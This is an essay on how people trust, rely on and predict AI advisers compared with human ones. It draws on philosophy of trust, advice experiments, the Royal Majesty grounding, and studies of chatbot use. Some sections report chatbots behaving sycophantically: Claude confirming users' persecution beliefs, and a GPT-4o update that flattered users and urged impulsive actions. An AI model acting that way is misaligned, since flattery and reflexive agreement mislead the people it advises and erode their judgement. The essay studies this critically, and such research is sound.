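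This definition leaves out purpose, Lee and See's remaining basis for trust. Jacovi and colleagues regard trust in a model's developers as trust between people. They use "trust" only for AI systems to which users attribute intentions, though they maintain that no AI system has any. A user may feel betrayed when the system breaks the contract, but the developer was the one obliged to keep it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore agree with Ryan about who is responsible, although they are willing to call the user's attitude trust.

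The definition also requires the user to perceive a risk. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. This criticism applies to many experiments with AI advisers, in which a participant loses at most a few cents by following a wrong answer.

### A chatbot with commitments of its own

Ryan wrote before chatbots were in wide use. Developers now train some of them to have a consistent character, such as being honest and considerate in every conversation. This could help a user predict what a chatbot will do in situations she has not yet seen, because honesty applies to more situations than a habit of recommending caution. On Baier's account, however, consistency alone lets the user rely on the chatbot, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits, but does not give her grounds to trust it.

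A chatbot with such a character may also write that it cares about the bakery, or promise to warn the bakery's owner of any danger. The promise matters more on Hawley's account than on Baier's, since people can make commitments without any warmth. But making a commitment takes more than saying the words. A friend who promises a warning takes on a lasting obligation. It gives her a reason to speak up even when it is awkward, and she owes an apology if she forgets. A chatbot that keeps no record of the conversation can't keep such a promise on its own. If the company replaces the model next month, it is also unclear what would still be bound by the promise. The company could adopt the promise and make sure later versions kept it, but the commitment would then be the company's.

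If a system had commitments of its own, it would meet Hawley's condition, and a user could have a complaint against the system as well as against its maker. Ryan would presumably still ask whether the system could be held responsible for breaking those commitments. On the goodwill account, the user could still only rely on the system, not trust it, unless it also cared about her.

The user would still need evidence that the system was competent, since a committed adviser can be wrong. Its answers might also become harder to predict. An adviser committed to the bakery owner's interests could not recommend caution every time, because some of her plans would deserve support.

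### Cases nobody foresaw

Baier's fuller account of trust explains why people want more from an adviser than predictable answers. She argues that trusting someone means letting them take care of something one values, with some discretion over how they do it. A reader of her paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier replied that officials in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day as a security precaution. A parent trusts the child to do something sensible if the mailbox is sealed, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge or wander off in search of another box. The parent can trust the child to do this without having thought of sealed mailboxes.

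This discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed the parents' trust, even if he meant well. Discretion also lets a negligent surgeon or plumber pass off the result as an honest judgement that turned out badly. Baier therefore thinks trust leaves people especially vulnerable to harm they have not yet noticed.

So a failure of trust is different from a failed forecast. Suppose a landlord offers the bakery owner premises rent-free for the first year, with the right to leave at any time. Her accountant has always told her to wait, but now he tells her to take the lease. She predicted his advice wrongly, but he has done what she trusted him to do. The bank's chatbot tells her to keep her job and save for another year, which is bad advice even though she predicted it perfectly.

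She should also respond differently to the two kinds of failure. When she mispredicts an adviser's answer, she has reason to revise her idea of how it reaches its answers. If her accountant had steered her away from the lease to please a rival tenant, she would have to reconsider everything else she had left to him, since he might also deceive her about her taxes. Operators of the simulated milk plant had no such reason to generalise, and their distrust of one component did not spread to the others.

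A person's goodwill or commitments give some reason to rely on him in situations his record does not cover, though he may not be competent to handle them. If a chatbot has neither, its user needs another reason. She might understand its method well enough to know how it would handle a rent-free lease. If she does not, a record of good results justifies trust only if the past cases resemble those she will face, as Jacovi and colleagues point out. The bank's chatbot may have been right to advise caution on hundreds of ordinary leases, but this is little evidence that it would be right about a rent-free one, and its usual reply would not alert her to the difference.

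## Experiments that compare human and machine advisers

The bakery owner might get the same advice to wait another year from her accountant and from a chatbot, but treat it differently. She may be reacting to knowing that one of them is a machine, or to how the machine behaves, such as giving longer answers or making odder mistakes. Many experiments have compared human and machine advisers, but only some can separate these causes. Predictability could matter in both cases, because people may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and the machine may actually be easier or harder to predict.

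### What people expect of a machine

Trust between people depends heavily on loyalty, goodwill and shared values. Lee and See point out that a machine has no intentions that could make it loyal, though it reflects its designers' purposes and people may attribute motives to machines that talk. Trust between people, unlike trust in a machine, is also reciprocal. Each person knows that the other is forming an opinion of them, and may behave well to get good treatment in return.

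Lee and See describe an experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) let people hand over control of a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant, a setting Muir and Moray had also used. Some believed they were handing it to an automatic controller and others to another operator, but the same program ran the pump in both cases. People who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed colleague, but this belief made no difference with the controller. Trust was also more closely related to handing over control when people thought they were dealing with a machine. The researchers suggest that operators feel solely responsible for what a machine does but feel they share responsibility with a colleague.

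Another difference is that people often expect machines to be almost perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* says people usually assume this about a machine they have not yet seen at work, and gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its answers before they learned that it invented references. An ordinary error rate will disappoint people who expect perfection. Lee and See cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) as finding that such people may stop using a machine once they see it make mistakes. People in that research were more likely to reject good help from an automated aid than from a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid.

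*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that divides the schema into a high expectation of how well automation performs and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. People who held one belief did not necessarily hold the other, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how far trust fell after an error.

An example shows why the all-or-none belief might matter more. Suppose the bakery owner expects both a bookkeeping program and a human bookkeeper to be right 95 per cent of the time. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the program is flawless and a 10 per cent chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. After one error she knows that it is faulty, so she expects it to be right 50 per cent of the time. She thinks nine bookkeepers in ten are careful and right 96 per cent of the time,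 while the tenth is careless and right 86 per cent of the time. One error makes it more likely that her bookkeeper is careless but doesn't prove it, so she still expects the bookkeeper to be right 93 per cent of the time.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

A review of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour found statistical formulas 10 per cent more accurate on average than human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite this review in *Algorithm Aversion* and ask why people still often prefer a human forecaster. Their five studies, with about 2,400 participants, tested whether seeing a formula make mistakes makes people less willing to use it.

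In one of these studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They predicted how successful real students had been compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Ten of the predictions earned $1 each if they came within five percentiles of the truth. Participants chose whether their earnings for all ten would depend on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some had seen how the model did on 15 other students, some how they did themselves, some both and some neither.

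The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. This was true whether the human forecaster was the participant or a stranger, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the reluctance to use the model.

This experiment concerns the adviser's error rate. Participants had to choose one forecaster for all the students, so to choose well they needed to know only which forecaster was more accurate. The model's record gave them this information, but participants who saw it made worse choices than those who did not.

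Expecting a machine to be consistent may increase the loss of trust after an error. A program that misjudges one student will misjudge an identical one in the same way, whereas a person may only have slipped, or may learn from the mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues note that earlier writers explained algorithm aversion partly by the belief that people improve with experience and algorithms cannot learn. The prospect of a repeated error is a good reason to avoid the program for similar cases, but it does not justify rejecting the program altogether in favour of someone who makes more mistakes. Such distrust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity.

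People who reject a machine may never find out that they were wrong. Lee and See note that operators can't see how an automatic pump controller performs unless they switch it on, so their trust has little chance to recover. But they cite evidence that seems to count against the idea that a first error is especially harmful. Trust held up better when a machine's reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose.

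Later experiments also cast doubt on whether people forgive machines less than humans. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, participants received help from an adviser that was perfect at first, then made mistakes, and then was perfect again. The researchers described the adviser to different participants as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Trust fell after the mistakes and then recovered, and participants were about equally forgiving of all three. They trusted the supposed expert most, the AI less and the novice least.

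*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a similar result for loan decisions by about 280 people. Those who had seen the adviser fail strayed about 50 per cent further from its recommendations than those who had not. Whether the adviser was presented as a person, an AI or a simpler decision support system made no detectable difference to this distance. However, participants reported more trust in the person (an average rating of 84.7) than in the AI (76.4) or the simpler system (78.3). In Lewandowsky and colleagues' plant, too, trust dropped quickly when performance declined, whether people thought a colleague or a controller was responsible.

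These experiments varied only what people believed about the adviser, and they found no special penalty for a machine's errors. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, however, compared real human predictions with a real model's, so the model may have made different kinds of mistakes. The studies also measured different responses to mistakes, such as how people rated an adviser and whether they staked ten predictions on it.

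### Identical advice with different labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised their estimate. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed to 152 would have put a weight of 0.45 on the advice.

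The advice was the average of many earlier participants' guesses. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm. The table shows the average weight on advice in four experiments. The last experiment repeated the photograph task but attributed the human advice to a single participant.

| What participants estimated | Advice attributed to people | Advice attributed to an algorithm |
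|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight (one human adviser) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The man weighed 164 pounds, so participants in every group would have done better to follow the advice more closely. The algorithm label made them more accurate by reducing their usual reluctance to take advice. When 52 other people could choose between seeing an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 75 per cent chose the algorithm's. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the results for the dating task. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

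Logg and colleagues do not think their results contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose paper others often cite as proof that people generally dislike algorithms. In that paper, participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human. Most participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments also had no chance to see the adviser fail, so their appreciation reflects what they expected of an algorithm rather than experience with one.

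The preference was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm and their own estimate. People tend to overrate their own judgement whoever the adviser is. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation, even though the automation copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. When a study only has people choose between themselves and a machine, researchers can therefore mistake overconfidence for a dislike of machines.

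The preference was also weaker among professionals who regularly make forecasts. They gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy. Expertise can help people spot an adviser's errors, but it can also lead them to discount advice they should take.

In these experiments, advice labeled "algorithm" was compared only with advice from anonymous strangers who had no special knowledge. The ranking in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* suggests that the same people might have preferred a human expert. A label can change how competent people assume an adviser is as well as whether they think of it as a machine, so it is hard to isolate a preference for humans or machines as such.

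### When people prefer each kind of adviser

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 people. It proposes that people's preference depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the decision requires attention to an individual's circumstances. People preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal attention. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

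This could explain why the bakery owner might accept a program's estimate of her tax bill but want a person's opinion on whether to leave her job. Predictability is separate from the two considerations but could contribute to both. If a machine treats similar cases alike, people may think it more capable when a question has a right answer, such as the size of a tax bill. They may also suspect that it will overlook whatever is unusual about their own case, which would count against it in a decision like leaving a job. The meta-analysis does not test this idea.

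*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary published by the American Marketing Association, describes another meta-analysis, which found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only judged its quality. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan from a human adviser, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to act on it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision mattered less to people personally.

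Similarly, the other meta-analysis found that AI appreciation was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants also said they preferred automated aids but rejected them more. However, Logg and colleagues measured behaviour and still found appreciation. Still, researchers who only ask people to rate advice may overestimate how readily people will take a machine's advice.

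*AI aversion or appreciation?* also found stronger appreciation in studies that showed each participant only one kind of adviser than in studies that let participants compare the two. A direct comparison may remind people what a human can offer. The 75 per cent who chose the algorithm's estimate of a man's weight are an exception, perhaps because the alternative was a random stranger's guess.

Risk may make a human adviser more appealing. Pearson et al. (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. The riskier the task seemed, the more participants trusted the person. They trusted the tool less as their workload increased, although the flight simulation suggests that busy people also check a machine less.

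### Advice from language models

Most classic experiments used simple formulas that gave a number without reasons. A chatbot can explain its answers and respond to objections, which might make people treat it more like a human adviser.

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions on 25 academic subjects. The students received advice from a GPT model, labelled as coming from either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", and could then revise their answers. Neither the label, a written justification, nor the correctness of the advice significantly affected how much weight students gave it, so there is no sign that they could distinguish good advice from bad under either label. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the label made similarly little difference to how much flattering advice influenced people.

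People may be more reluctant to take a language model's advice about how to treat others. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), participants played games in which they could gain by being selfish, and received advice from a human or a generative AI. They preferred the human advice and were willing to pay more for it. Those who received it also cooperated more and gave more to others. The paper suggests this may be because AI seems to lack empathy, or because people find it easier to excuse selfishness after machine advice.

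These results fit the idea that people want human advice on personal or moral decisions, but they don't show that people hold language models to the old standard of near-perfection. Zhang's experiment used an early model and a small sample of students, and people who now use much stronger chatbots every day may have different expectations.

### Predicting a machine and a person at the same task

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, directly compared how well people can predict a machine and a human. They used a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves and on average landed safely only 10.5 per cent of the time.

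Participants then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the landing, and participants guessed whether it would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but did not learn which guesses were correct. The researchers chose the recordings so that each pilot succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Only some participants knew which pilot they were watching. The table shows how often participants guessed correctly. The figures for all landings are calculated from the other two.

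| | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Told which pilot: successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Told which pilot: failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Told which pilot: all landings | 59% | 68% |
| Not told: successful landings | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Not told: failed landings | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Not told: all landings | 58% | 66% |

People were better at predicting the human, both when he succeeded and when he failed. Their guesses about the AI were better than tossing a coin, but someone who had guessed "success" every time would have been right in 60 per cent of cases. (Participants did not know that most landings succeeded.)

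If they had taken over whenever they expected a crash, participants who knew the pilot would have intervened in 54 per cent of the AI's crashes and 66 per cent of the human's. They would also have interrupted 38 per cent of the AI's successful landings and 30 per cent of the human's. But the experiment measured only guesses, and the downsides of interfering could change how people act on their guesses.

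Telling participants who the pilot was made no detectable difference, so the gap must come from how the pilots flew. The human usually tried to steady the ship above the landing area before descending. The AI, which had learned by trial and error over many games, tended to touch down outside the flags and slide along the ground until it was between them. A participant who saw the ship drifting away from the target could easily have mistaken a normal approach for a failing one.

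Participants did not realise that the AI was harder to predict. Their estimates of how many guesses they had got right were almost the same for the two pilots, close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human. A supervisor with these beliefs would see no reason to watch the AI more closely. Participants who were better at landing the ship were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate. A participant whose own success rate was ten percentage points higher than another's tended to estimate their accuracy about two points higher.

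The result comes from a single game and an AI that flew unusually, so it does not show that machines are harder to predict in general. Participants also got no feedback, so they could not learn what the AI's odd approaches led to. Its habits may have been regular enough for people to learn with practice, like the predictable errors in the missile game. Kandul and colleagues cite other research in which people predicted machines well when the machines classified images, but much less well when the machines played complex strategy games.

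### Separating the label from the behaviour

The lunar-lander experiment could rule out the label as the cause because half the design left it out. Other experiments can answer only part of the question:

| What differed between the advisers | Examples | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | Logg and colleagues; Zhang; Lewandowsky and colleagues | How people react to the belief that the adviser is a machine |
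| Only the behaviour, with no label | Jones and colleagues' human and chatbot advisers | How people react to what each adviser does |
| The behaviour, with and without a label | Kandul and colleagues | Whether knowing the adviser's identity adds to the effect of its behaviour |
| The label and the behaviour together | Dietvorst and colleagues | Only their combined effect |

A fuller design would also use false labels, showing some people the AI's landings under the human's name. Researchers could then test whether people forgive a strange approach more readily when they think a person is flying, or recognise a familiar one less readily when they think a machine is flying.

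The label experiments show that people can treat two advisers differently even when both behave identically. A real difference in predictability can't explain this, but an expected one could. Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that people prefer moral partners whose behaviour they can predict. If they also expect machines to be more consistent than people, this preference should favour machines. Yet players in the games of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* preferred human advice, so something else must have mattered more to them, at least when choosing whom to consult.

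In research on cooperation, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI to cooperate and then exploited it more than they would a person. Uncertainty about the AI is unlikely to explain this, because someone who exploits a partner's cooperation is counting on it. People may feel that they owe a machine nothing, which is the lack of reciprocity that Lee and See describe. Something similar could happen with advice. If the bakery owner ignores her accountant's warning, she may have to explain herself at their next meeting, but she can ignore the chatbot without offending anyone.

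## What deployed systems show

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and participants lost little or nothing by following wrong advice. People may use a deployed system for years, with their savings or a ship at stake, and no researcher controls how often it is wrong. But observation provides no control group of similar people using a less predictable system. It can show that people relied on a wrong answer, but seldom why they did.

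### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

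About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and makes no allowance for wind or current. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect this change. It steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions, while wind and sea pushed the ship westwards for more than 33 hours. (Lee and See's figure of 24 hours is too low.)

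The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps when it lost the signal, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what these letters meant and read the ship's coordinates from the same screen every hour, yet all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. Several other safeguards also failed:

| Safeguard | Why it did not reveal the error |
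|---|---|
| Alarm for bad position data | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate. After the fault, both came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. |
| Plotting the position by hand every hour | The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. |
| Map on the radar screen | It showed the ship where the GPS receiver placed it. |
| Alarm for shallow water | It was still on its harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three. |

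A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The third officer regarded Loran-C as a backup to use only if the GPS failed.

The officers' expectations also misled them. On the evening of the accident, the chief officer was watching for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. An object appeared on the radar at the time, bearing and distance he expected, so he took it for the buoy without checking by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, on the next watch, took no action when lookouts reported red lights, which were on Nantucket. He never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the captain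 he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and he again did nothing.

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have stopped using two independent sources because the GPS had been consistently reliable, with very few errors, for three and a half years. It cites the 1993 flight simulation experiments as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. However, the second officer, who ignored the most warnings, had joined the company less than six weeks before the accident. He can't have become complacent through years of watching this receiver work, although he may have adopted the habits of colleagues who had.

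The officers could also predict some of the system's errors. They had learned that GPS positions were unreliable during episodes they called "chopping". They could usually recognise these episodes because the radar map moved erratically and the position alarm sounded. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so they saw no sign of the one kind of failure they knew. Their familiarity with that failure may have made them less likely to suspect a different one.

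In the flight simulation, nobody could say how often people should have checked, because a missed fault had no stated cost. The answer is clearer here because the accident cost $7 million. If comparing the two navigation systems took a dollar's worth of an officer's time, it was worth doing whenever the chance of preventing such an accident exceeded one in seven million. Besides the crew's neglect, the NTSB blamed poor training and faults in the design of the bridge equipment, including the receiver's brief alarm and the receiver's position in the chart room, away from the main console. An accident report can't show how many other crews had the same habits and reached port safely.

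### Incident reports from pilots

Parasuraman and Manzey cite an analysis by Mosier and colleagues (1994) of reports that people working in American aviation had submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In 77 per cent of the incidents where the analysts suspected overreliance on automation, they found a probable failure of vigilance, meaning that the crew had not been watching closely enough.

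This figure does not measure how often pilots rely too much on automation or how dangerous that is. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the reports are voluntary and NASA does not verify them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report an incident within ten days, so pilots have a particular reason to report when they may have broken a rule, such as by flying at the wrong altitude. Pilots have no incident to report if they ignore the autopilot throughout an uneventful flight, and they can't report mistakes they never notice.

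Analysts would have to know how common inattention is on ordinary flights to tell whether it causes incidents. A figure of 77 per cent among incidents would suggest a serious risk if crews were inattentive on 5 per cent of ordinary flights, but no added risk if they were inattentive on 77 per cent of them. The analysts may also have suspected overreliance because a crew had missed something, which would make a high figure almost inevitable.

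### Conversations with Claude

Conversations with a chatbot leave a record whether or not anything goes wrong, so researchers can count ordinary cases as well as bad ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS. (Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy.)

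The researchers had language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One version of Claude discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or leave personal decisions to it and act against their own values. If it rated a risk as moderate or higher, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

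| Danger | Conversations with severe potential for harm | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements that are not the user's own | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

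These rates are rough. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level. However, the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a conversation as moderate when a person considered it mild. Even infrequent mistakes matter when the harm is rare. If the model wrongly found signs of false beliefs in one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. But much harm would leave no sign in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, though they warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

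False beliefs developed much more often because Claude agreed with what users already thought than because it made something up. In the worst cases, users described ordinary events, such as a technical fault, as evidence of persecution. Claude confirmed the suspicion, and they came back with a larger one. They asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and treated each confirmation as proof. In conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, users rarely tested what Claude told them.

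Other users asked Claude what to write to a partner or relative and sent the message almost unchanged. Some soon regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. By contrast, most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret. The study can't measure what share of users regretted following Claude, because it examined each conversation separately. Someone who regretted a message a week later would be counted only if she returned to the same conversation to complain. Regret was also one of the signs the model used to identify harmful actions, so it was bound to be common among the cases the model found.

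In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, approval was above average for those with moderate or severe potential for harm and for those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, but this may be largely because users expressed regret in many of those cases. As in the experiments on sycophancy, users' approval is a poor guide to whether the advice served them well.

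These findings don't measure predictability, because nobody asked users what they expected Claude to answer. A user who has received 20 confirmations has good reason to expect another, and if she does, she should learn nothing from it. Yet some users became more certain. They may have expected agreement and still counted it as evidence, or treated each reply as a fresh judgement. People who recognised the pattern and stopped asking would be missing from the long conversations, so the study can't show how many users are put off by predictable agreement.

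The potential for harm also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers did not follow individual users, so they cannot tell whether the same people trusted Claude more as they grew used to it, which would be evidence that familiarity makes users careless. New models, a change in who chose to give ratings, and a greater willingness to discuss personal problems could all have contributed to the rise.

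### When a familiar chatbot changes

A product update can act as a natural experiment because it changes an adviser for many people who have learned what to expect from it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

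OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of the chatbot's behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The Claude study's finding about approval ratings shows how such feedback can favour agreement. More control may make a chatbot more predictable to each user, but it also lets users choose one that agrees with them.

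The ChatGPT update is a poor test of predictability because it made the model less predictable in one way and more predictable in another. ChatGPT no longer behaved as regular users had learned to expect, as in the controlled studies of updates, but it also agreed more consistently, which made its answers easier to predict once people had noticed. The company's statements describe how the model behaved but not what people did with its advice, so they can't show whether users followed more bad advice during those few days. A company could test this by releasing an update to a random half of its users first and comparing how often the two halves acted on wrong answers.

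In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake. He also said that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

Users may object to a model change because it disrupts their work or because they were attached to the old model. Someone who has refined her instructions to a chatbot over months knows which ones produce usable results and what to check afterwards. When the model changes, she loses that knowledge even if the new model is better, just as users in the assembly-line experiments lost money after an incompatible update. Someone else may miss the old model's warmth or feel that a companion has gone. Complaints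 about lost knowledge should come mostly from people whose tasks now go wrong, and should fade as they learn how the new model behaves. Users who were attached to the old model may go on complaining even when the new one's advice is just as good.

The protests contained complaints of both kinds, and people who protest publicly may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues offer some independent evidence of attachment. Among Claude users with strong emotional ties to the chatbot, most were attached to the AI system itself and a minority to a character they had invented for it. Some kept "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations, and were distressed at the thought of losing it. These people valued the chatbot's consistency for the sake of the relationship, not because it helped them judge advice.

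When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because only paying subscribers could still choose it. It also doesn't show why those users preferred it. Neither replacement provides good evidence that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong, because nobody has published a comparison of their decisions before and after.

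### What developers promise

Developers publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave, and users could draw on these as well as on experience to predict a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude acknowledges that fixed rules make a system more predictable and its failures easier to identify. Anthropic still prefers to develop Claude's judgement in most matters, because rules can't cover every situation, and it reserves absolute rules for a few extreme dangers. A user who knows this document can predict some of Claude's priorities, but seldom its answer to a particular question.

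The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a more specific promise that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user words the question. If ChatGPT kept to this, the bakery owner would get the same facts about her plan whether she described it as her own or as a friend's. This would make the chatbot's answers more informative, because she could no longer get agreement by asking for it.

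Both documents discuss dependence on the chatbot. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills should get a different kind of help. OpenAI asks the model to support people's relationships with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Neither passage is mainly about whether users check answers, so a chatbot could follow both and still have users who accept whatever it tells them.

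The documents describe what developers want their models to do, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 included a rule against sycophancy, two months before the update that the company had to withdraw. A user who relied on that rule would have predicted the updated chatbot's answers less accurately than someone who had noticed that it kept praising her.

### What people say about trust and checking

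*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly. Among employees who used it at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes because of AI.

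People can therefore rely on AI without being willing to trust it, as Lee and See's distinction allows. The figure for unchecked output includes people who skipped a check on something trivial as well as people who skipped one on a contract, so it does not show that two-thirds of employees are careless. The earlier calculations showed that checking everything can be a greater burden than the errors it prevents.

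In January 2026, Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, reported a smaller survey of software developers doing the same kind of task. Of more than 1,100 developers, 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar has an interest in such a result, and the 48 per cent leaves out developers who check most code but skip a throwaway script. Still, many developers evidently expect some errors and let some code through unchecked. Whether this is sensible depends on whether they can tell which code is likely to be wrong, which the survey figures don't show.

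Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may forget or exaggerate how often they check. They may also count checks that could not have revealed an error. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could truthfully have reported plotting the ship's position by hand every hour. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer may report that she checked, although the second reply can repeat the mistake in the first.
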